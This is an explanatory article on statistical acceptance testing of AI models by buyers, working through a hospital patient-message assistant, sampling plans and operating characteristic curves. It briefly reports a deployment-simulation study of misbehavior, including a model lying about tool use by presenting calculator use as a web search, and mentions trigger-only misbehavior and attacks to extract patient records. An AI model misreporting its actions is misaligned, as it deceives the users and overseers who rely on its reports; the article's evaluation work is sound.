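# Statistical acceptance testing of AI models by their buyers

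## Acceptance sampling and the buyer of an AI model

Acceptance sampling is the branch of statistics that helps a buyer decide whether to accept or refuse a delivery after inspecting only part of it. Manufacturers have used it since the 1920s, and armies since the Second World War, on goods such as telephone parts and ammunition. The buyer of an AI model can apply the same reasoning by running a set number of trials, counting the failures, and accepting the model only if a bad model would seldom fail so few times.

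The buyer needs a method like acceptance sampling because it usually sees very little of what it is buying. Suppose a company wants a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills. The company can send the model messages and read its replies through the seller's interface, but it cannot inspect the training data or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Queries cost money, and judging the replies often costs more because someone who knows the billing rules has to read them. The company can afford perhaps hundreds or thousands of trials before it must sign the contract or turn the model down. Public buyers face the same problem. Officials at five federal agencies told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that early testing and continuous evaluation were among their main challenges in buying AI. Officials at four agencies said they were not prepared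 to share lessons from past AI purchases because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect any.

Auditors call this kind of contact with a model black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it as the ability to send a system any query and see its response, with its internals kept hidden. They argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, mainly because replies are evidence about the system itself, while other forms of access yield less conclusive evidence. The same test also works on models of any design, and a buyer can run it before putting the model into service. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Cen and Alur agree with them that queries cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.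 But replies are the right kind of evidence for a buyer who wants to know how often a model will fail at a given job. The exception is a model that misbehaves only on a trigger that test queries almost never contain. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that no black-box test can reliably estimate the risk in that case.

### From telephone parts to ISO 2859

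Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, which needed to check parts that arrived in large lots. Inspecting every piece often cost more than it was worth. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929), the buyer specifies two numbers. The tolerance is the share of defective pieces above which a lot is unsatisfactory, and the consumer's risk is the probability that inspection passes a lot exactly at the tolerance. The method then uses probability theory to derive a sampling plan from these numbers.

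In Dodge and Romig's example, a lot holds 1,000 pieces, the tolerance is 5% defective, the consumer's risk is 10%, and 1% of the factory's pieces are normally defective. The inspector draws 130 pieces at random and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. If he finds four or more, he inspects the other 870 as well. Many other pairs of sample size and allowed defects would protect the buyer equally well. Dodge and Romig chose this pair because it needs the least inspection when the factory performs as usual, about 164 pieces per lot on average.

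Acceptance sampling spread during the Second World War. The army could not test-fire every bullet, because none would be left to ship, but shipping them all untested would risk malfunctions in battle, as *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by NIST, the US standards institute, explains. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) follows the method from the Army Service Forces tables of 1942 and 1943 to a military standard, MIL-STD-105, which went through five versions between 1950 and 1989. The Defense Department cancelled it in 1995 in favor of a civilian standard. Its basic tables remain in that standard and in the international one, ISO 2859, according to *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* (Fortini, 2026). ISO published the current edition of the main part, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in January 2026 and now recommends it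 for maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as for manufactured goods.

### One model in place of a lot

Someone who buys a thousand lamps can ask what fraction of them is defective. The buyer of an AI model gets access to only one model, so the population the buyer samples is the set of responses the model would give in service. The quantity of interest is the failure rate p, the probability that a trial drawn from the mix of requests the model will receive ends in failure.

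Most of the responses a model will give do not exist yet, and their total number is not fixed. They are therefore more like the output of a production process than a crate of goods, a case that older acceptance sampling theory already covers. When Dodge and Romig calculated how often a plan would reject product of normal quality, they treated the sample as a draw from an infinite quantity of uniform quality. Under the same assumption, the number of responses the buyer inspects matters, but the fraction does not. Four hundred trials are equally informative whether the model will go on to answer ten thousand customers or ten million.

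Some assumptions of classical acceptance sampling fit AI models better than others, and the assumption of a constant defect rate fits best. Dodge and Romig required that all the pieces in a lot come from the same essential conditions, which a factory can only approximate. A model with frozen weights meets this requirement rather well, because the same weights produce every reply. But the buyer is testing a service, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists its other parts: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each request), the filters, the documents that the service retrieves, and the routing of requests. The seller has to keep all of these fixed during the test, but may not do so afterwards.

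To inspect a model's replies by pass or fail, the buyer must first define a pass. A gauge can settle whether a pin is too thick, but nothing comparable exists for a reply about a disputed bill. The buyer must decide whether handing the customer over to a human counts as success, and whether a clumsy phrase counts as much as wrong advice. The buyer must also define what counts as one item. For a model that sorts emails, one message and one reply make a natural trial. For a billing dispute, which can take many messages to resolve, Zhao treats the whole conversation as the unit, with a stated beginning, end and turn limit.

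A sample is random when chance alone decides which members of the population enter it, with known probabilities, so nobody's preferences can bias it. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, describe numbering a chip for each piece, mixing the chips in a bowl and drawing some out. Random sampling is harder for the buyer of an AI model, because the requests the model will receive don't exist yet. The buyer has to build a population to sample from, usually from records of past requests. The result is the buyer's usage distribution, a description of which inputs the model will receive and how often.

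If the buyer assumes the wrong mix of requests, every later result can be wrong too. Zhao cites results from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine requests in ten resemble the easier test, the model fails on about 13% of all requests. If the two kinds are equally common, it fails on 27%. The paper had no real usage data and used benchmark datasets instead, which is reasonable for developing a method but a poor basis for a purchase.

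Test results depend on the wording of requests as well as their subject. Zhao also reports a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another older model, moved by as much as 76 percentage points when they changed only the format of the prompt. A buyer that tidies up its customers' messages before testing is therefore sampling from the wrong population. Each trial is random in two ways, because the request is chosen at random and the model can answer the same request differently on each attempt. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) models the system as a probability distribution over answers for each query.

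The arithmetic also assumes that trials are independent, like repeated coin tosses. This means that, for a model with a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of another. Fifty questions about the same billing error are not independent, because one misunderstanding of the error would probably make most of the answers wrong. Zhao warns that 2,000 connected responses can hold substantially less information than 2,000 independent trials. The buyer can greatly reduce these connections by drawing each request separately and clearing the model's memory between trials, although some will remain.

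Three parts of the classical scheme fail for most model purchases:

- Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect. Human raters of model outputs disagree with one another, and AI models that serve as judges have biases of their own, for instance toward longer answers.
- In their procedure a rejected lot gets a full inspection, and the inspector replaces every bad piece. Nobody can inspect all the future responses of a model, so rejection has to mean refusing it or sending it back to the seller for changes.
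- ISO intends its main tables for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process. Much of the buyer's protection comes from rules that tighten inspection when quality drops. A single purchase has no series. For isolated lots the previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), sent users to each plan's operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate, or to a separate set of plans.

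A buyer who looks up a sample size in the standard's main table and applies it once gets less protection than the standard's name suggests, so it is better off working out its own plan.

### Accepting a model, checking a batch, ranking on a benchmark

People also use sampling for a different task, checking work that a model has already done. Suppose the company has had 10,000 old complaints sorted into categories. The labels form a finite, complete lot, so the 1929 method applies almost unchanged. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, use it on batches of labeled data and find that it can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. A batch that fails can go back for relabeling. Accepting a batch settles only whether to use that batch, since next month's complaints may be harder.

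Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The top-ranked model may still fail too often for the buyer, and the fifth-ranked may be good enough. According to Executive Gov's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by NIST statisticians (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), formally distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Even the broader figure covers only questions like the benchmark's, and the buyer's customers may ask different ones. Researchers at Princeton University, who ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs, describe their findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

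Benchmark designers often choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses. Zhao compares this to debugging and uses an old study of nine large IBM software products to show why such testing cannot measure reliability. About a third of the faults in those products would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A long list of faults is useful to the seller's engineers, but the buyer still needs to know how often its own users will encounter them.

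### What 95% confidence means

Zhao gives a sample criterion for the billing service: accept it only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. Suppose the company runs 400 independent conversations and four of them fail seriously. The observed rate is 1%, but luck may have flattered the model. To see how much, suppose that the true rate is 2.5%. The company should then expect ten failures. The probability of exactly k failures is

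P(k) = C(400, k) × 0.025^k × 0.975^(400 − k),

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 400 trials fail. Adding up the cases from k = 0 to k = 4 gives 2.8%. So few failures would be a rare piece of luck for a model that bad, and the company accepts. With five failures the sum is 6.5%, which is above the 5% that the criterion allows, and the company rejects.

The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a model would have exactly a 5% chance of doing this well or better. For four failures in 400 trials, it is about 2.3%. The "95%" means that if buyers calculated bounds this way for many models, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate of the model tested. Cen and Alur compare this sort of test to a legal presumption. Here the company presumes that the model is unacceptable, and the evidence has to overturn that presumption.

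**A 95% confidence bound does not mean that the accepted model has a 95% probability of being safe.** Suppose sellers offer 1,000 models, of which 950 have a failure rate of 2.5% and 50 have a rate of 0.5%. The company applies the same rule to all of them and accepts about 26 of the bad models (2.8% of 950) and about 47 of the good ones (95% of 50), so roughly 36% of the accepted models are bad. With the same test, that figure would be about 3% if only half of the models on offer were bad, and 100% if all of them were.

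Dodge and Romig wrote that a consumer would prefer a guarantee about the share of bad lots among those delivered, and that such a guarantee depends on two probabilities: that a bad lot comes up for inspection, and that the inspector passes it. They had no trustworthy figure for the first, so they limited only the second. It is still easy to confuse this limit with the guarantee the consumer would prefer. Klie and colleagues define the consumer's risk correctly as the probability of accepting a bad batch, but a few lines later treat it as the probability that an accepted batch is good.

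The bound covers only the failures the buyer chose to count, on the requests it chose to draw, so it does not by itself justify calling the model "safe". Zhao distinguishes reliability, which means delivering the required service, from safety, which means freedom from intolerable harm. A model that rarely fails can still do disastrous harm, and frequent failures may be harmless. Dodge and Romig noted in 1941 that vitally important characteristics might not be suitable for sampling where every piece could be inspected. A buyer can never test a model on every possible request, so it has to decide which harms to count, and how, before the first trial.

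## Turning a safety requirement into a countable failure rate

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an assistant to answer one million patient messages a year, and its draft contract says the assistant must be safe. Nobody can count violations of that requirement. Two doctors could read the same thousand answers and disagree about whether the assistant had passed, and the seller could dispute either verdict.

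Hospitals are already buying such systems. According to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), a health system in Connecticut has launched an assistant that explains lab results, answers questions using the patient's medical record and flags possible drug interactions. Health systems in California and Indiana have introduced another assistant, Emmie. People ask chatbots about diet and insurance, but some also describe symptoms that would normally prompt an emergency call, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

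A testable version of the hospital's requirement might be to accept an assistant if at most 0.5% of its answers to the hospital's normal mix of patient messages break the written safety rules, and to reject it if 2% or more do. The acceptable rate, p0, is 0.5%, and the rejectable rate, p1, is 2%. Over a year, these rates amount to 5,000 and 20,000 bad answers. The hospital separately counts critical failures, which are answers that could cause a death. It has to decide each part of this requirement before it sends the first test message.

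### One answer, one conversation or one patient

The hospital counts each answer to a patient message as one trial, with the earlier conversation supplied as context. If it had instead counted each whole conversation as a trial, or everything one patient receives in a year, the same assistant would have a very different failure rate.

Suppose that 0.5% of answers fail, that failures are independent, and that a conversation contains four answers. The share of conversations with at least one failure is then 1 − 0.995^4, or about 2.0%. So the assistant is at the acceptable rate if the hospital counts answers and almost exactly at the rejectable rate if it counts conversations. For a patient who receives forty answers in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. If failures instead cluster so that every failing conversation goes wrong in all four answers, the rate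 per conversation is also 0.5%.

In real use, too, the share of users who receive an unsafe answer can be much higher than the share of conversations that contain one. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7 for safety, and each conversation received the score of its worst answer. Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of the conversations were high-risk, but 52% to 62% of the users had received at least one high-risk answer.

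Developers sometimes publish figures that mix the units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Its model card reports harmful responses on four of 328 test prompts (1.2%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Each of the four prompts could have drawn one to five harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

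Counting answers suits the hospital because its contract is for a volume of messages and a nurse can judge one answer fairly quickly. But some failures develop over several turns. For example, an assistant might ask four sensible questions about chest pain and never tell the patient to call an ambulance. The hospital can count this as a failure of the answer that should have included the warning.

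It should also draw messages at random from the whole log, rather than take one message from each of a random set of conversations. The second method would give too little weight to messages in long conversations, which may be where the assistant fails. In a sample of about a thousand from a million messages, few will come from the same conversation, so the sampled messages will still be nearly independent, as the arithmetic assumes.

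### Writing the failure rule

The easiest rules to apply are the ones a reader can check without clinical judgment. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for patients, found that the most common safety shortcoming was leaving out the number of the suicide and crisis line. The agents recognized that a patient was suicidal and still didn't give the number. Anyone can check an answer for that. The hospital's list might include:

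- If a message describes any symptom on the emergency list, the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care now.
- If a message mentions suicidal thoughts, the answer gives the crisis line.
- No answer tells a patient to start, stop or change a prescribed medicine without talking to a clinician.
- No answer conflicts with the allergies, conditions or medicines in the patient's record.
- No answer reveals information about another patient.

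An answer fails if it breaks any of these rules. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a paper by Stanford researchers, sorts the errors in AI-drafted replies much more finely, into five domains and 59 codes. A pass-or-fail test doesn't need that many, but going through such a list forces a committee to decide awkward cases in advance, such as whether an incomplete answer fails.

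The hospital also has to decide how to count refusals. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, counts an appropriate "I don't know" as a success. That is sensible, but an assistant that refers every patient to a nurse would then get a perfect safety score. The hospital needs a separate requirement for usefulness to rule out such an assistant.

The rule also has to state what information the judge receives. Advice to fast is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their AI judge a profile of each user, built from that person's earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. If the assistant can read the patient's record, the judge should have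 it too.

The failure rate on their scale also depends on which scores the buyer counts as failures. They counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk, a cutoff they chose themselves. Only 4.4% to 6.0% of conversations got the lowest score, 1, so the same conversations give a failure rate of about 5% if only a 1 counts as a failure, or more than 20% if anything up to 3 does. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the way of eliciting harm as well as on the model. A seller's published failure rate is comparable with the hospital's 0.5% only if the seller used the same rules and the same kind of messages as the hospital.

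### Separating the failures that could kill

A buyer can borrow the scales hospitals have long used to grade harm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes scales from the World Health Organization and a US health agency that run from no harm to death. Those scales grade what happened to a patient. An acceptance test doesn't affect any patients, so the judge has to grade the harm an answer could have caused, as an older scale for medication errors does.

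Worked examples make such grades more consistent. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 on which "stop your insulin" is a 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is a 1. An answer with several faults takes the grade of its worst fault. Adding the grades would be meaningless because they only rank harms, and two mild faults don't amount to a dangerous one.

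The hospital needs a separate class for critical failures because a single failure rate doesn't distinguish them from minor ones. Two assistants might both break a rule in 0.5% of answers, but only one of them has failures that could kill somebody. One in a hundred of its failures is of the "stop your insulin" kind, which comes to 50 such answers a year. A test on 1,000 messages would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the hospital would probably see none and couldn't tell the two assistants apart. It can still reject an assistant for one critical failure in the test, however low the ordinary rate is. But finding none in a test of this size is very weak evidence that the critical rate is low enough.

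In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists reviewed and edited GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented questions from cancer patients. They reported a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings and a risk of death in one. Because GPT-4 is several generations old and the questions were invented, these rates are a poor guide to what the hospital would buy today. The types of error are more useful for defining a critical failure. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was, and relatively few got the medicine wrong, so the definition should cover false reassurance as well as dangerous instructions.

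### Building the test population

The best source of test messages is the hospital's own log of past messages, with names and other identifying details removed. Sorting the log into strata, or groups of similar messages, shows what the assistant will mostly be doing. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where wᵢ is the share of messages in stratum i and, in this formula only, pᵢ is the failure rate within stratum i. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms and existing conditions were high-risk, against 8% to 12% of those asking for general health information.

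| Stratum | Share of messages | Failure rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and paperwork | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| General health questions | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Medicines | 15% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| Symptoms | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| All messages | 100% | | 0.50% |

This assistant is exactly at the acceptable rate. If the hospital tested it on equal numbers of messages from each stratum, it would expect a failure rate of 0.95%, nearly twice the true figure. The simplest way to avoid this is to draw the main sample at random from the whole log, so that every kind of message appears about as often as it does in service. The hospital can draw extra symptom messages to examine them more closely, but it must report those separately or weight them down when calculating the overall rate.

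A change of season could also change the overall rate in the table. If symptoms rise to 30% of messages in winter and paperwork falls to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.98% even though the assistant hasn't changed. A log covering a full year is therefore safer to use than one covering a quiet month.

Even a full year of messages doesn't quite represent what the assistant will receive, because patients wrote them to nurses. They may write to a machine at different hours, or about things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. A small pilot, with staff checking every answer before it is sent, would show how much the new messages differ. The hospital should also withhold the test messages from the seller, who could otherwise tune the assistant to them.

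Misuse and deliberate attacks belong in a separate report. O'Brien distinguishes people who ask for forbidden information by accident from those who do it on purpose. A mother's request for her adult son's test results should stay in the main sample because it is part of ordinary traffic. But the hospital cannot give a fixed weight in the table to someone who spends an evening trying to trick the assistant into revealing strangers' records, because attackers keep changing their methods according to what works.

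Testers also shouldn't count each of the attacker's messages as a trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. Another trial requires a different attacker who starts again with nothing carried over. The attack report should give the number of campaigns, what the attackers tried and how many succeeded, but none of these results should count toward the 0.5% figure.

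### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has tested how well replayed conversations predict a model's behavior after release. The study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The method picks a user's message at random from recent traffic, keeps the conversation up to that point, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. AI graders with fixed instructions check the answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers with each kind of misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real traffic to measure how accurate the forecast was.

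The forecasts were good on the whole. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that had provoked misbehavior before, and it covers only forbidden content such as harassment. The two methods can be compared on 13 changes of that size, of which the simulation got 12 right and the usual test 7. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The hospital's two rates differ by a factor of four, so an error of that size would often leave its decision unchanged.

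For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues had predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many. An error that large would change an acceptance test's result from a clear pass to a clear failure.

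They traced the worst errors mainly to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and less to changes in what users wrote. If the simulation had matched the real system exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is useful to the hospital, which has more control over the setup than over its patients. It should test the assistant with the same interface, instructions and access to records that the assistant will have in service. It should also not assume that it will get the same accuracy as OpenAI, since the study excluded business customers' traffic and every conversation with an attached file.

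A buyer without its own log can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison of general chatbots, but a hospital's patients probably differ from WildChat's users more than ChatGPT's users do.

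The method is less able to measure rare failures. OpenAI says it could measure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages, which would be five failures a year at the hospital. The limit is higher for new kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of cases. A fatal type of error just below that rate could occur 28 times a year at the hospital. Williams and colleagues add that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

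Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also point out this loss of resolution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They stress that a failure probability is meaningful only relative to a stated distribution of prompts, and this matters for common failures as much as for rare ones.

### From the test messages to the patients' messages

Test messages come from a distribution Q, and messages in service come from a distribution P. Kaur argues that a test without failures on Q, however large, puts no upper limit on the failure rate on P unless something links the two distributions. For example, a model might fail on every message of one kind and on no others. If that kind almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the traffic in service, the test would almost certainly find no failures, yet nearly every answer in service would fail.

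A hospital could easily build a milder version of this flawed test by accident. For example, a team that tests only in English learns nothing about how the model answers messages in Spanish. Running more tests in English doesn't help, because Spanish messages still have no chance of being sampled.

What the buyer needs is an explicit assumption about how far P can differ from Q, and two simple ones lead to usable limits. Both take it for granted that the model responds to a given message in service as it did in the test. One assumption is that no kind of message is more than K times as common in service as in the test. The failure rate on P is then at most K times the rate on Q. In the winter example, symptoms became three times as common and nothing else grew, so a rate of 0.5% could rise to 1.5% at most. (The actual rise was to 0.98%.)

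The other assumption allows for messages that the test missed. If they make up a share e of the traffic and the rest resembles the test, the failure rate on P is at most (1 − e) times the rate on Q, plus e. If the rate on Q is 0.5% and 1.5% of messages are in a language the test left out, the rate on P could be as high as 1.99%. A very small gap in the test population can therefore raise the failure rate by nearly the difference between p0 and p1. The hospital can check both assumptions against its logs after the launch, but only for differences it thinks to look for.

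Public safety benchmarks are a poor substitute for the hospital's own messages. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Both benchmarks consist of requests meant to draw harmful answers from a model. Kaur measured similarity in wording, and also similarity in meaning, using a neural network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between the benchmarks and the real queries. The benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so a buyer can't approximate ordinary use by running both.

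Kaur points out that ordinary traffic is only part of what a model receives in service, alongside misuse and deliberate attacks. A benchmark of hostile prompts could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks. Nobody can check this, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur also notes that prompts with similar wording can have different failure rates. The comparison gives the hospital a good reason not to use a benchmark score as an estimate of its 0.5%, but it doesn't show how wrong that estimate would be.

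### Who chooses p0 and p1

The 0.5% and the 2% are matters of judgment, and people who agree on all the relevant facts can still disagree about them. Whether 5,000 answers a year that break a safety rule are acceptable depends on how bad the typical failure is and on what would happen to patients without the assistant. If patients now wait two days for a nurse to reply, rejecting a fairly good assistant also does harm.

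People make errors too, so their failure rate is a useful comparison. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for poisoned patients. Errors with a high potential for harm appeared in 2 of 256 records written by physicians (0.8%), 5 of 256 produced with ChatGPT and 8 of 256 produced with DeepSeek. Two errors are too few to set a standard, and writing records is a different job from answering patients. The hospital could get a better figure by having its judges score a sample of its nurses' past replies under the same written rules. It would still have to decide whether the model should match the nurses or do better.

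The hospital sets the rejectable rate separately, by judging how often an assistant would have to fail for the hospital to insist on rejecting it. For failure rates between 0.5% and 2%, the hospital would tolerate either decision. A narrower gap would protect patients better but require more trials.

The seller should not choose these numbers, since it gains from a lenient standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority fix the acceptable failure rate before any testing, and says the choice must be defensible to the people the system affects. Where no regulator has set a limit, the hospital's board should decide, because it answers for patient care and can weigh the consequences of the two possible errors. The technical team can tell the board how many trials each choice would require. Patients bear most of the harm and don't sign the contract, so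 the board should hear from their representatives before it decides, and it should publish the two rates.

The board also has to set the rules, the message mix and the two rates before the first result comes in. Otherwise, a team that finds two failures too many can usually reclassify two borderline answers as passes, and may do so in good faith. The hospital can guard against this by dating these decisions and sending the seller a copy, without the test messages, before testing begins. If it later finds a badly written rule, it should correct the rule and test again on fresh messages.

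## Sample size, allowed failures and the operating characteristic curve

The hospital has set an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% and a rejectable rate of 2%. It must also decide how often it can tolerate a wrong decision at each rate. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting an assistant that fails 0.5% of the time (the producer's risk, alpha) and at most a 10% chance of accepting one that fails 2% of the time (the consumer's risk, beta). These four numbers determine the smallest test that meets both limits, which uses 462 messages and allows at most five failures.

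### From single trials to a curve

A sampling plan (n, c) runs n trials and accepts if at most c of them fail. To find how often it accepts a model with failure rate p, start with three trials and exactly one failure. The failure can come first, second or third. Each of these sequences has probability p × (1 − p) × (1 − p), because the trials are independent, so the total is 3p(1 − p)². In general, a particular sequence with k failures in n trials has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), and there are C(n, k) such sequences. The plan accepts if k is anything from 0 to c, so

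P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to k = c.

The cumulative binomial distribution gives the probability that the plan accepts an assistant. For an assistant that fails on 1% of messages, the hospital's 462 trials produce no failures with probability 0.96%, one with 4.49%, two with 10.46%, three with 16.20%, four with 18.78% and five with 17.37%. These sum to 68.26%, so the plan, which allows up to five failures, accepts such an assistant about two times in three.

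Repeating the sum at other failure rates gives the operating characteristic (OC) curve. The table shows several points on the curve for the hospital's plan. It also shows a much shorter test, which the model passes only if no trial fails.

| True failure rate | Bad answers a year | 462 trials, at most 5 failures | 114 trials, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89.2% |
| 0.25% | 2,500 | 99.9% | 75.2% |
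| 0.5% (p0) | 5,000 | 97.0% | 56.5% |
| 0.75% | 7,500 | 86.3% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| 1.5% | 15,000 | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| 2% (p1) | 20,000 | 9.96% | 9.99% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 0.6% | 3.1% |

A perfect test would accept every assistant with a failure rate below some limit and reject every one above it, so its curve would drop vertically at that limit. With any real sample, the curve slopes, and a larger sample makes it steeper. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with 52 trials and three failures allowed. The probability of acceptance is 99.8% at a defect rate of 1%, 50.2% at 7% and 11.5% at 12%. A plan that small can separate very low defect rates from very high ones, but it would be useless for telling 0.5% from 2%.

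### How four numbers fix the plan

The two rates and two risks set two conditions on the curve. It must be at or above 1 − alpha at p0 and at or below beta at p1. NIST writes these conditions as two equations in n and c and notes that they have no simple, direct solution. Because n and c are whole numbers, there is usually no exact solution, so a computer searches for the smallest plan that keeps both risks within their limits.

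Klie and colleagues describe a search that is short enough to follow by hand. Fix the number of allowed failures, starting with zero. More trials make acceptance less likely for every model that ever fails, which helps the buyer and hurts the seller. So each value of c has a minimum number of trials that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit, and a maximum that does the same for the producer's risk. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no test with that c can satisfy both sides, and the search moves on to the next c. For the hospital the results are:

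| Failures allowed | Fewest trials for a consumer's risk of at most 10% | Most trials for a producer's risk of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 10 |
| 1 | 194 | 71 |
| 2 | 265 | 164 |
| 3 | 333 | 274 |
| 4 | 398 | 395 |
| 5 | 462 | 523 |

With four failures allowed, the hospital needs at least 398 trials and the seller can accept at most 395, so no number of trials suits both. With five allowed, any number from 462 to 523 works, and 462 requires the least testing. Rounding down to 460 would raise the consumer's risk to 10.2%. Because the numbers of trials and allowed failures must be whole, the actual risks are usually a little below their limits, and with 462 trials the producer's risk is 3.0%.

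An assistant can pass with five failures in 462 trials, an observed rate of 1.1%, which is more than twice the acceptable rate of 0.5%. The allowance is meant to keep a model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% from losing the contract when, by chance, it fails more often than that in the test. A model with a true rate of 2% would produce about nine failures on average.

The number of allowed failures depends mainly on the ratio between the two rates, and for a given ratio the number of trials is inversely proportional to the rates. If the hospital wanted to reject at 1% instead of 2%, the ratio would fall from four to two, and the smallest plan would need nearly 2,500 trials and allow 18 failures. The board should see figures like these before it fixes p0 and p1, since halving the rejectable rate here requires more than five times as many trials.

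### The zero-failure test

Many people's first idea for a safety test is to allow no failures. The arithmetic is then very simple. The sum has only one term, so a model passes with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to at most beta at the rejectable rate and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(beta) / ln(1 − p1).

For the hospital this is ln(0.1) / ln(0.98) = 113.97, so it needs 114 trials. The consumer's risk is still just under 10%, but the test needs only about a quarter as many trials. If a nurse takes five minutes to judge an answer, the hospital pays for nine and a half hours of work instead of 38 and a half.

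The shorter test mainly disadvantages the seller. An assistant with the acceptable failure rate would fail it 43.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the longer test. To have a 95% chance of passing the shorter test, an assistant would need a failure rate of about 0.045%, about one-eleventh of the rate the hospital called acceptable. Rejecting an acceptable assistant also hurts the hospital, which loses a product it wanted, and its patients, who go on waiting for a nurse's reply.

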